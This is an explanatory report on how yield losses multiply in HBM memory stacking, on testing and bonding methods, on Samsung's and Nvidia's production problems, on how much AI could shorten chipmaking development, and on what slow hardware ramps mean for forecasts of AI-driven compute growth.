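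Grinding leaves the dies thin enough to bend, and they can warp as they cool because copper, silicon and filler shrink by different amounts. A warped die can lift some bumps off their contacts and squash others until the solder touches a neighbouring bump. The connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so the assembly machine must place each die to within a few micrometres or less. Small tilts also add up from layer to layer, and Patel and colleagues note that unevenness which is acceptable in a few layers can become unacceptable higher in the stack.

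Heat is harder to remove from a stack than from a single die. The cooler sits on top, so heat from the base die has to pass through every layer above it. Jaesik Lee of SK hynix said in a talk that the oxide between the dies conducts heat poorly and makes up a larger share of the stack when the dies are thinner (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so a stack that passes a test while cool may fail under load.

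Power also has to reach the top of the stack, but refreshing the memory cells draws a lot of current, and the voltage drops on the way up. In HBM3E, SK hynix fitted almost six times as many power TSVs and cut one of these voltage losses by up to 75%. Patel and colleagues think that HBM makers have more trouble with yield when making the dies than when stacking them, partly because of these demands.

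Large packages also warp. In *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) report seeing severe warping in a test package 240 mm square that Intel displayed at a conference. They also expect short circuits and open joints to become much more likely when bumps are less than 25 micrometres apart, because each bump contains very little solder at that spacing.

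Engineers can calculate how a package will bend and how hot it will get, but they cannot calculate which of its many thousands of joints will fail. The same is true of vias on a wafer.

### How the losses multiply

Layer yields multiply, as the yields of process steps do. If each layer joins successfully with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | 20 layers |
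|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Even a 99% yield per layer is demanding. SK hynix lists more than 20,000 TSVs for its HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If a layer has 20,000 joints and all must work, a 99% yield allows only about one bad joint in two million. Spare signal paths and parallel power connections loosen the real requirement somewhat.

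Stacking losses add to those in die production and final assembly. Suppose 80% of memory dies pass their test, each of 12 layers joins with a 99% yield, and the packaging company attaches eight stacks and two processor dies with a 99% yield for each. The final assembly then yields 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

| Stage | Yield of the stage | Share of all memory dies still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Die production | 80% | 80% |
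| Stacking | 89% | 71% |
| Final assembly | 90% | 64% |

The memory maker therefore has to produce about 150 dies for every 96 that reach a customer, although no single stage looks bad.

Shorter stacks waste fewer good dies. From 96 good dies, a company can build eight 12-layer stacks, of which 7.1 work on average, or twelve 8-layer stacks, of which 11.1 work. Most of that increase comes from using fewer dies per stack rather than from higher yield. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that some customers were considering fewer layers so that they could build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

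### Testing before assembly

If 80% of a company's dies were good and it stacked them without testing, only 7% of 12-die stacks would contain no bad die. Companies therefore test the dies on the wafer and stack only those that pass, which they call known good dies.

The test has to be very thorough, because each added die raises the chance that a stack contains a bad one. If the test misses 5% of the bad dies in this example, about 1.2% of the dies that pass are bad, and 14% of the stacks contain at least one bad die. If it misses 1%, only 3% of the stacks contain one.

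SK hynix also tests each finished stack before it goes into a package. If 2% of stacks are faulty and the test finds them all, the company loses only those stacks. If the test misses them all, about 15% of packages with eight stacks will contain at least one faulty stack. One faulty stack then usually wastes seven good stacks and two good processor dies, because the packaging company can't easily remove a stack after filling the gaps around its joints.

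Tests before assembly can't find damage that happens later. A joint may crack when the finished package cools, or a die that was flat on the wafer may warp on the interposer. According to ServeTheHome's account of the SK hynix talk, memory used to be the last part added to a system. In AI packages it goes in early, so the stacks have to survive the heat and stress of later steps.

Early tests also miss some existing faults. The bumps are too small and fragile for test needles, so engineers usually make contact through larger pads elsewhere on the die. As a result, some of the fast connections between memory and processor are not fully tested until the dies are in the package. Testing at high temperature and full speed finds more weak dies, but it takes longer and needs more expensive equipment.

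### Film, reflow or direct copper bonding

Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies and press each die down with a heated tool. The heat melts the solder and softens the film, which fills the gap. The pressure holds a thin die flat while its joints form, but it can damage the bumps. The process is also slow because the machine must repeat it for every layer.

SK hynix places all the dies first and then heats the stack once to melt the solder in every layer, a step called mass reflow. It then injects a liquid moulding material that fills the gaps and hardens. The method is faster because the company can heat and fill many stacks at the same time, and the material carries heat away better than the film does. SK hynix also adds dummy bumps, which carry no signal but conduct heat. However, no tool presses the dies flat, so the company must control warping in other ways.

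ServeTheHome's live notes reverse the comparison, with film better at removing heat and reflow better at handling warped dies. The notes are probably wrong, because Lee said the main manufacturing challenge for SK hynix's own 16-layer stacks was filling the gaps and controlling warping.

Both methods are approaching a height limit. The HBM4 standard limits a stack to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard processor wafer, because a stack taller than the processor beside it would obstruct the cooler. SK hynix has 12-layer HBM4 in mass production for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and customers are now testing its 16-layer version (Financial News (2026)). If the base die in a 16-layer stack takes 50 micrometres and each of the 16 gaps takes 7, the memory dies can average at most about 38 micrometres. Tom's Hardware gives their thickness as around 50, but sixteen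 dies of 50 micrometres would total 800, which exceeds the limit even without the base die and gaps.

Direct copper bonding, also called hybrid bonding, removes the gaps between dies. The manufacturer polishes the surfaces extremely flat, places the dies together at room temperature and heats them above 200 °C. The silicon dioxide on adjacent dies bonds together, as do the copper pads. With a base die of 50 micrometres, the memory dies could average 45 micrometres in a 16-layer stack, or 36 in a 20-layer one. A 20-layer stack would need dies only slightly thinner than those in the 16-layer example with bumps.

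Removing the filler also helps heat leave the stack. Ahmad and colleagues report Samsung results in which copper bonding lowered a stack's thermal resistance by about 19% compared with bonding by heat and pressure, and by 29% when the stack had four times as many pads. In a complete package with two processor dies and eight stacks, the memory's total thermal resistance fell by only 3.5% with air cooling and 7.7% with liquid cooling, because much of the resistance lies outside the stack. Samsung estimated that such a package could use about 4% more power at the same temperature.

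The main objection to copper bonding is its yield. It joins two hard, flat surfaces, which can't even out small differences in height as molten solder can, so a single particle may keep the dies apart over an area much wider than itself. Patel and colleagues say an acceptable yield is extremely difficult and expensive to reach even with two layers. SK hynix has verified a copper-bonded stack of 12 dies but did not disclose its yield (Wccftech).

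Memory makers have put off switching from bumps to copper bonding as long as stacks with bumps still fit within the height limit. Samsung committed to copper bonding for HBM4 in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but the HBM4 standard had raised the limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which made the switch less urgent. Lee does not expect copper bonding to be ready for HBM4E, the next version, so SK hynix would use it in HBM5 at the earliest. The industry is also discussing a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks, which would delay the switch further.

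### Samsung from HBM3E to HBM4

Nvidia tests a supplier's memory before buying it in volume. In May 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E had failed these tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung rejected that account, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Samsung had not failed a test but still had engineering work to do. Korean media reported that Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E did not pass until September 2025, long after SK hynix had begun supplying Nvidia.

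Neither company has published a technical explanation. The film holds in more heat, which could have contributed to Samsung's trouble, but it can't be the full explanation because Micron also used film and supplied HBM3E to Nvidia before Samsung did. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that all three companies got much lower yields on HBM than on ordinary memory, and that Samsung's were the lowest.

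Samsung announced its first mass-production shipments of HBM4 on 12 February 2026, slightly ahead of SK hynix and Micron. It had switched to a newer DRAM process, called 1c. All the yield figures since then are press estimates, most of them from South Korean newspapers:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Estimated yield | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Samsung | about 60% | 1c DRAM dies |
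| April | Samsung | below 60% | DRAM dies for HBM4 |
| August | Samsung | 80%, up from below 60% in February | HBM4, stage not stated |
| August | SK hynix | 80% range | HBM4, stage not stated |
| November | SK hynix | above 70% | HBM4, stage not stated |

TrendForce gives the February figure in *NVIDIA May Relax HBM4 Specs* (2026), the April figure in *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) and both August figures in *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026) puts Samsung's August yield slightly lower, at "close to 80%". The November estimate for SK hynix comes from *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026).

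The meaning of the 80% depends on which stages it covers. If it covers only the stacking of 12 layers, the average yield per layer rose from 95.8% to 98.2%, and losses in die production are additional. If it covers everything from the DRAM wafer to the finished stack, and 85% of the dies are good, then 94% of the stacks must work. That requires an average yield of 99.5% per layer, which would be a much better result. If it covers only the DRAM dies, it doesn't measure stacking yield.

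The reports also disagree about Samsung's starting yield. The newspaper ETNews said that 1c DRAM yields had passed 80% early in the year, while other estimates were 60% or less. ETNews may have been describing ordinary 1c memory, whose dies don't need TSVs.

Korean media give several reasons for the improvement. TrendForce relays one report that credits progress with the film process, and ETNews credits the better DRAM. *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로* (강, 2026) credits Samsung's ability to do every stage in-house and cooperation between its divisions. These explanations are compatible, but none of the reports measures how much each contributed. Samsung had reportedly planned to reach 80% only at the end of 2026.

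The speed a part must reach to count as good also changed. Nvidia reportedly raised its requirement above 11 gigabits per second per connection during development, which forced all three suppliers to redesign their memory. Nvidia denied that this had delayed production (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay*). In February TrendForce relayed a report that Nvidia might accept parts running at 10.6 gigabits per second as well as 11.7. The August reports don't give the speed parts had to reach to count toward the 80%, so a lower requirement may explain part of the rise.

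Sales are firmer evidence that Samsung has recovered. Its share of worldwide HBM revenue rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026 (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). In October, Samsung said HBM4 made up about 60% of its HBM sales, according to Sean. Customers would not buy this much memory if it failed their tests. But high prices can make HBM profitable even at a poor yield, so the sales don't confirm the 80% yield figure.

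Samsung's chip chief told executives in August not to take HBM4's success as proof that the recovery was complete (Wang, 2026, *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*). By July, the company's HBM4E had reached a "reliability yield" above 70% in internal tests (Chen, 2026, *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*). The term probably means the share of samples that passed stress tests, so the figure isn't comparable with a production yield.

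SK hynix told investors on 28 October, without giving numbers, that its yields in both die production and assembly were among the industry's best. It also said HBM4 had beaten its planned yield, so it had raised the target (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). A yield in the 80% range in August, followed by one "above 70%" in November, would look like a decline if both estimates used the same definition, but SK hynix's statement makes a decline unlikely. The estimates more likely cover different stages, or at least one is wrong, so readers can't use them to tell which company is ahead.

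### Nvidia's change to Blackwell

In early August 2024, the news site The Information reported a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell processor (Fortune (2024)). Press reports put the resulting delay at about three months (Data Center Dynamics). On 28 August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had changed the processor's mask "to improve production yield" (The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*). Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts the same day that the change was complete and that the chip had needed no functional changes (Fierce Sensors). In October he said that the flaw had lowered the yield and was entirely Nvidia's fault.

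Nvidia has not explained the physical cause of the flaw in its Blackwell GPU. Capacity Media's *Nvidia fixes design flaw in its next-gen Blackwell GPU* says that TSMC found the flaw in the processor die. In August 2024, SemiAnalysis blamed the package, which it said warped because the processor dies, the small silicon bridges that connect them, the interposer and the substrate expanded by different amounts when heated. Nvidia then redesigned the top metal layers and the bumps of the processor die.

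Both accounts can be true, because a die's layout can cause a failure that appears only in the package. SemiAnalysis's account would also explain why a new mask raised the yield without changing what the chip does. But Nvidia has not confirmed this outside analysis.

If the correction changed only the top layers, it would have been much quicker than a full redesign, because the factory could have stopped wafers before those layers and finished them with the new masks instead of starting again and waiting months. Nvidia kept to its plan to start production in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and later reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for that quarter. The flaw still cost the company money. In its accounts for the quarter to July 2024, Nvidia attributed part of a fall in profit margin to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material.

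A die can pass every test on the wafer and fail only once it is bonded to materials that expand differently when heated, so testing the dies more thoroughly would not have prevented a failure of this kind. Engineers can look for such failures before the real processor exists by building packages from dummy dies with the planned size, bumps and materials, then heating the packages and measuring how they bend. The fault may not appear, however, if the dummy's bumps or metal are arranged differently from the processor's.

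## How much of the schedule AI could remove

AI can shorten development by speeding up parts of the work or by reducing how often engineers have to do them. Bohn and Lapré break a learning cycle into planning an experiment, setting it up, running it and analysing the results. AI helps most with planning and analysis, but when an experiment needs finished wafers, running it takes most of the time.

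### Where the time goes

Engineers' thinking time goes into diagnosing faults, choosing tests, and writing recipes and reports. AI can shorten nearly all of these tasks. Kaushik's system, for example, wrote a failure report in 48 seconds.

AI can do less to shorten wafer processing, because a 30-minute etch will take just as long until someone finds a faster recipe. But better scheduling can reduce the time wafers spend in queues, and simulation can save processing time by making some tests unnecessary.

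AI can shorten part of the measurement work. Software can sort images as fast as a microscope produces them and choose where to image next. But someone still has to cut a slice of the chip, and the electron beam still has to scan it. Models that estimate film thickness from a tool's sensor data also let engineers measure fewer wafers.

Tool delivery depends mostly on suppliers and installation crews. According to 이's *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (2026), SK hynix plans to open the first cleanroom of its new factory in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter. Setting up the tools and processing those wafers would therefore take eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens. A development team can avoid this wait if its process runs on tools the company already has.

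AI can't shorten a stress test, because aging chips too quickly causes damage that wouldn't occur in normal use. But it could make some tests unnecessary by helping engineers show that data from an earlier process still apply.

### An invented example

Suppose a new process needs 12 learning cycles, one after another. Each takes 60 days: 40 to process wafers, 10 to measure them and 10 for analysis. A 1,000-hour stress test then adds 42 days. These numbers are invented, but they show which savings matter most. Each row of the table keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

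| Improvement | Cycles | Days per cycle | Days of learning | Total with stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 | 720 | 762 |
| Instant analysis | 12 | 50 | 600 | 642 |
| Half as many cycles | 6 | 50 | 300 | 342 |
| Processing in half the time | 6 | 30 | 180 | 222 |

Instant analysis alone saves only 120 days. If a task takes up a fraction f of the schedule and AI makes it s times faster, the whole schedule becomes faster by a factor of

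speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Analysis takes up a sixth of each cycle, so reducing analysis time to zero would speed up learning by a factor of only 1.2. Choosing better tests saves more time, because each skipped cycle also saves the time spent on processing and measurement. Halving the number of cycles would cut the original 720 days to 360, even if analysis got no faster.

Fast analysis can also lengthen the schedule if it is less reliable. If wrong diagnoses add three cycles, the team needs 15 cycles of 50 days, or 750 days, which is longer than the original schedule.

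As the other parts shrink, the fixed ones matter more. The stress test's share of the total time rises from 5.5% to 19%. Tool delivery can also become a bottleneck. Suppose the last two cycles need a new machine that takes 270 days to arrive and start working. In the original schedule, it is ready long before engineers need it. In the fastest schedule, engineers finish the first four cycles on day 120 and then wait 150 days for the machine, so the total rises from 222 days to 372.

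### Gains that companies have reported

The largest published figures are for computing. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its processors and software made TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times faster on average. It also claimed a 20% to 50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" for calculating mask corrections, compared with ordinary processors (CPUs). Cycle time here presumably means how long the calculation takes, not how long a wafer spends in the factory. These are claims by a vendor that is also a major TSMC customer, although TSMC's chief executive endorsed the work in the same announcement.

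SK hynix reported a similar gain in November 2026, in a comparison of two kinds of hardware. Kim Jeong-hwan, a team leader there, said that calculations of heat and mechanical strain across a whole chip ran more than 30 times faster on NVIDIA's graphics processors than on a CPU running 32 threads (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*). If such calculations took up half of the ten analysis days in the invented example, a 30-fold speedup would save 58 of the 720 days, or 8%.

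The speed-up reported for a machine-learned simulator also depends on which computing is counted. Wong criticises studies that claim to cut a calculation from days to less than a second but ignore the computing needed to generate the training data.

Companies have published fewer numbers for work on the factory floor. TSMC says it uses AI to optimise the learning curve of its leading processes, but doesn't give a result. In its announcement, NVIDIA described a "significant reduction in process variation" at TSMC and "notable improvements in fab productivity" from faster scheduling, also without figures. The closest thing to a factory-wide measurement from TSMC is the 1% or 2% productivity gain that Wei mentioned in January 2026. A gain of that size is worth a lot of money at a factory that makes billions of dollars' worth of wafers, but it would barely change a development schedule.

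One of TSMC's larger reported gains came from a layout change that it does not credit to AI. TSMC replaced large, disordered patterns in its test circuits with small, orderly ones so that engineers could locate faults faster. It reported that failure analysis had become more than 70% more efficient on average by September 2025. The company doesn't define efficiency, so the figure could mean that each analysis takes 70% less time, or that engineers complete 70% more analyses in the same time, which would cut the time for each by 41%.

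Micron has published the figure that comes closest to measuring a whole ramp. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said the company's 1-gamma memory process had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous generation. If the earlier ramp took 12 months, this one took six months if "50% faster" means half the time, or eight if it means one and a half times the speed. Mehrotra also said Micron had analysed five times as many wafer images as a year earlier and doubled the useful data it collected from its tools, and that both improved yield. But Micron did not define a mature yield or say how much of the faster ramp came from AI, and the two processes also differ.

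Mehrotra reported productivity gains of up to 30% to 40% from generative AI, but only in selected uses such as writing code. In the invented example, a 40% gain across all the analysis work would shorten each analysis from ten days to about seven, saving 34 days in total.

Samsung, Intel and the equipment makers have provided less evidence. Kanarik gave no figures for Lam's combined searches on real processes, and it is unclear whether AI contributed to Intel's falling 18A costs. In October 2026 Applied Materials opened EPIC, a research centre in Silicon Valley where chipmakers and equipment engineers work together. Samsung's chief technology officer expects it to speed up work from development to practical use, according to 권 (2026), in *어플라이드, 美 반도체 R&D센터 공개…삼성·SK 참여*. This expectation concerns the centre as a whole rather than AI.

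These figures are good evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks, but weak evidence of how much sooner a process reaches the market. Measuring that convincingly would require comparing how many cycles and days similar development projects need with and without AI, and none of the figures comes from such a comparison.

### Can better choices halve the number of cycles?

There is good reason to think AI could save many learning cycles, because people already differ widely in how fast they learn. Bohn and Lapré write that a better strategy for experiments can change the rate of learning tenfold in some situations. At one chipmaker they studied, raising yield by 10 percentage points took fewer than 10 units of production in some cases and more than 200 in others (they disguised the size of a unit). If AI could bring the slow cases closer to the fast ones, it would save far more than half the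 cycles in some projects. However, part of the difference came from more resources for experiments and from knowledge gained on other products, which better choices of experiments alone would not supply.

AI could also let engineers skip early experiments. Bohn and Lapré describe stages of knowledge, each needing a different kind of test. Engineers first find out which variables matter, then whether raising one helps or hurts, then how large the effect is across a range of settings. For a familiar material, a language model that draws on the literature may be able to answer the first two questions without new experiments.

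The last stage is harder because companies have little data near the target and physical models can't easily fill the gap. Another reason, Kim said at the SK hynix talk, is that each year's new products bring new tools and materials, so engineers have much less time than in other industries to make a model accurate before it goes out of date.

More settings make the shortage worse. Wong's rule of thumb is that a model needs about three values of each parameter to learn a trend, which means 3ᴺ examples for N parameters, although careful sampling reduces the number. Wong's group had tried at most seven parameters with conventional machine learning, and accuracy fell as the number grew. Models also extrapolate poorly. One of the group's models could make predictions for a range of parameters with 3.7 to 4.6 times the volume of the range it was trained on. With ten parameters, a volume 4.6 times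 as large lets each one vary over a range only 16% wider.

SK hynix hopes to get around the shortage with a model of etching that learns from a few examples and then generates more. Kim said a production etch has at least five stages, so the number of combinations grows very quickly. The model is meant to reproduce existing simulations faster, so engineers can try many conditions before they use a wafer. It would still repeat the simulator's mistakes, and SK hynix has not said how many wafers the model has saved.

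Language models may weaken this objection, since they start with general knowledge rather than no data. Wong describes their rapid improvement at writing input files for a device simulator. Early in 2024, an open model needed training on 7,000 examples to describe a nanowire with 18 parameters, and GPT-4 did worse than that model even when given examples. By July, GPT-4o could do the task from a few examples without that training. Current models are much stronger. But checking a guess about the shape of a real hole requires a wafer, while a simulator can check an input file immediately.

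Halving the number of cycles would take large gains in both finding causes and tuning near the target. Suppose that six of the 12 cycles in the invented example go to each. If AI removes four of the cycles spent finding causes and two of those spent tuning, six remain. If it can't help with tuning, it has to remove all six cycles spent finding causes. Halving therefore seems plausible for a process that resembles earlier ones, but optimistic for one with new materials and a new transistor.

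### Can early measurements replace finished wafers?

A measurement that predicts the final result early can save more time than faster analysis. Bohn and Lapré give the example of HIV treatment trials, which were slow because infected people could take years to develop AIDS. In the 1990s, researchers learned to measure the amount of virus in the blood, but they first had to show that it predicted the disease. They did this using stored blood taken from 1,600 patients ten years earlier. More than 99% of the patients with the lowest levels had survived six years, compared with 30% of those with the highest. Later trials confirmed that treatments that lowered the level also slowed the disease, and the measurement cut the learning cycle from years to months.

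AI could search a factory's archive of production data for similar early signs of later failures. NVIDIA says that TSMC's system condenses hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps into inputs for its models. A tool with more sensors is more likely to have recorded something useful.

The main objection is that steps interact. Bohn and Lapré note that tests on part of a system work best when the parts are fairly independent. At the wire maker Bekaert, the four main stages affected one another so strongly that testing a single stage was risky.

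An early test can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose engineers try 12 ideas in short tests of 10 days each, then check the result on finished wafers in one 60-day cycle. This takes 180 days, compared with 720 if each idea went through its own full cycle in turn. If the check reveals an interaction, they run three more short tests and another full check, which adds 90 days. They would still finish early after five such interactions and would break even after six.

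Factories already use short tests widely, so AI can be credited only with the additional cases in which it makes an early measurement trustworthy. Those cases will be rarest at the start of a new process, when the archived data comes from wafers made with the old one. A signal that predicted failures in fin-shaped transistors may not predict them in transistors built from stacked sheets. Richer sensors are therefore easier to justify for the production ramp, when engineers can check a signal against thousands of finished wafers, than for early development.

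### Can factories run more tests, faster?

AI could design and analyse far more experiments than a team of engineers can, so a factory could try more ideas in each cycle. Internet companies have run experiments on a very large scale. Bohn and Lapré report that Google was running up to several hundred a day, and could detect an improvement of one part in 10,000 because a test might include a million searches in a day. But a search costs almost nothing, and the much higher cost of advanced wafers would limit how many experiments a chip factory could run.

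Parallel tests also can't speed up discoveries that each depend on the one before. If a blocked contact stops current from reaching a transistor, engineers can't find out whether the transistor leaks until they fix the contact. If four of the 12 hypothetical cycles must run in sequence for this reason, the work takes at least 240 days at 60 days per cycle, however many tests run side by side.

Shorter queues would help every test. A common approximation for the average wait at a tool is

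wait = V × u/(1 − u) × t

Here t is the average processing time and u is the fraction of time that the tool is busy. V measures how irregular arrivals and processing times are, and is 1 when both are completely random. Suppose that wafers spend 25 of the 40 processing days in queues, with tools busy 90% of the time. Buying 12.5% more tools would lower u to 80% and cut the waiting to 11 days. If better scheduling also halved V, the waiting would fall to less than 6 days, and the total, including processing, would be about 21 days instead of 40.

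Processing time could be halved, but only part of the reduction would come from AI scheduling, and the rest would come from extra tools. Hot lots already halve the time for a few wafers by delaying the others. Companies are reluctant to leave tools idle when customers want more chips than the companies can make. Micron expected longer lead times and higher costs for new wafer capacity around the world in 2026, which makes spare tools harder to get.

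Robots could remove some of the delays that people cause. Uko (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* that the three memory makers want common charging equipment for robots from different manufacturers, as they move towards factories without people. Large factories already carry wafers automatically, so robots would mainly take over other jobs, such as maintenance. A shared charger is an early step and gives little indication of when robots could service an etch chamber.

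Access to tools limits suppliers as well. A company that develops a new gas or machine part needs to test it on a production line, and few factories want to risk their wafers on it. SK hynix is building a $654 million test line for Korean suppliers, due to open in May 2027 (Dina (2026), in *Trinity Fab*). EPIC, a $5 billion centre, brings together materials research, tool development, integration and trial production (Oreskovic (2026), in *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*). These used to take place at separate sites, and EPIC is meant to remove the delay this caused. Its founding partners are TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and Micron. If AI produces many more promising ideas, facilities like these will become more valuable, because they limit how many ideas can be tested.

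### Faster work on harder processes

Even a large saving may not make new processes arrive sooner, because each generation is harder to develop than the last. SK hynix executive Lee Sunghoon said in February 2026 that the time and resources needed for next-generation memory were rising. The company had limited the increase by developing technology that several generations could share. Lee expected AI to find good process conditions with fewer experiments and to evaluate more materials in less time. But Lee's goal was only to maintain the current interval between generations, and even that depended on partners sharing data they now protect as trade secrets.

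In the invented example, suppose the next process needs 18 cycles instead of 12, or 1,080 days instead of 720. If AI removes a third of the cycles and all the analysis time, the work takes 600 days. That is 44% less time than it would take without AI, but only 17% less than the previous process took. If the next process needs 24 cycles, the same improvements reduce the work to 800 days, which is still 80 days longer than the previous process took without AI.

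## What slow ramps mean for forecasts of AI-driven hardware growth

Some forecasters expect a hardware feedback loop, in which AI designs better chips or helps build more of them, and the added computing power improves AI further. The loop's speed depends partly on how long an improvement takes to go from design to working chips in a data centre.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the non-profit research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and anything else that makes better use of existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories.

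| Loop | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to bring it into factories, many more to make the chips | about 65% | about 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | about 80% | about 10⁵-fold |

The last column estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute before it reaches physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips. The chances exclude the effects of regulation and conflict, and Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

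Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, base the chances of acceleration on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows. They estimate an r of about 1.2 for software, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6.

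Davidson and colleagues' estimate of r is much higher for chip technology. Historically, each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to this research, which lowers r from 5 to 3. They then double r because more computing power also lets companies train more capable models, and reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. They would lower it further to account for the limits of current technology, but still expect it to be well above 1.

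The 60% assumption is the weak point. The rest of the research is physical work, such as running wafers and building tools. Forethought defines chip technology as purely cognitive work but also says hardware experiments must take place in the physical world. With an r of 3, a thousand times as much thinking would raise computing power per dollar about a billionfold, even with no more test wafers. That is more than the estimated room for growth. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall and would not extend the formula that far, but r could fall early if engineers ran short of experiments rather than ideas.

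### Comparing the delays with real ramps

Davidson's earlier model, the compute-centric framework, already included a hardware delay. It predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them (Astral Codex Ten, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*). The framework splits software and hardware research into many tasks and automates them gradually (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

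The earlier model puts one year between a hardware improvement and its first use. Davidson told a reader that this was an average across improvements that do and don't need new factories. After that year, it takes more months or years to make enough of the new chips to matter. Another reader objected that ASML's improvements often take longer than the "months" in the 2025 analysis, and the authors agreed.

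A one-year delay is reasonable for a new chip design on an existing process, but too short for a new process. TSMC spent six years on N2, though some of that was research, which forecasters may model as effort rather than delay. Risk production and the ramp alone usually take about two to three years.

Forethought argues that the slowest parts of hardware research need not limit overall progress, because AI would automate the fastest parts first and could then help shorten the slow ones. It also argues that some slow parts, such as basic materials science, contribute little to progress. But Forethought counts ASML's research among the larger contributors, and ASML has to build and install new machines before they can print chips. The argument is therefore stronger for chip design than for lithography.

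### What a delay does to growth

A simple equation shows how much a delay matters. Let x be the amount of AI computing power, and suppose that it grows in proportion to what it was L years ago:

x′(t) = a·x(t − L)

Here x′(t) is the rate of growth at time t, and a is the strength of the loop. In the long run x grows as exp(gt), and substituting this into the equation gives

g = a·exp(−gL)

The table uses an a of 1 per year.

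| Delay L | Growth rate g per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years | 22,000-fold |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 290-fold |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 33-fold |
| 6 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 11-fold |

A delay slows the loop, but the growth rate g stays above zero however long the delay is. Shortening the delay speeds up growth about as much as strengthening the loop does. Starting from a three-year delay, halving L cuts the doubling time from 2.0 to 1.4 years, and doubling the loop strength a cuts it to 1.5. If AI can eliminate much of the development time, it would therefore speed up this kind of growth considerably.

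The equation describes steady growth, where r is 1. For other values of r, let x be the total research effort so far and replace x(t − L) with x(t − L) raised to the power r. Suppose r is 2, a is 1 and x starts at 1. Without a delay, x would become infinite after one year, which is physically impossible. With a one-year delay, and assuming x was 1 throughout the previous year, x reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two and 13 after three. Growth still accelerates, but it starts much more slowly.

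Real growth would differ from the equation's because the equation keeps a and L fixed, although AI might shorten the delay and shortages of tools or electricity might weaken the loop. The equation also omits physical limits on growth, the retirement of old chips, and spending by companies, which already buy more computing power every year whether or not AI helps to make it.

### Three routes to more computing power

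A single value of L is also misleading because companies can get more computing power in three ways, each with its own delay.

The quickest way to achieve hardware growth is to make a new chip design on a mature process. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that factories can easily switch to new designs, which let them move capacity to AI chips after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Forethought says that production of a new design can often start without delay. The wafers still take about four months to make, and packaging and corrections add to that, as they did for Blackwell.

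Giving AI chips a larger share of existing wafer output has probably supplied much of the recent growth. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The industry association SEMI projects that factory capacity for processes of 7 nm and below will grow by only 14% a year. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is so wide that most of the growth must have come from better chips and from AI's larger share of wafers. That share can't rise indefinitely. If AI chips used 10% of advanced wafers and their share doubled every year, they would use all of them in a little over three years.

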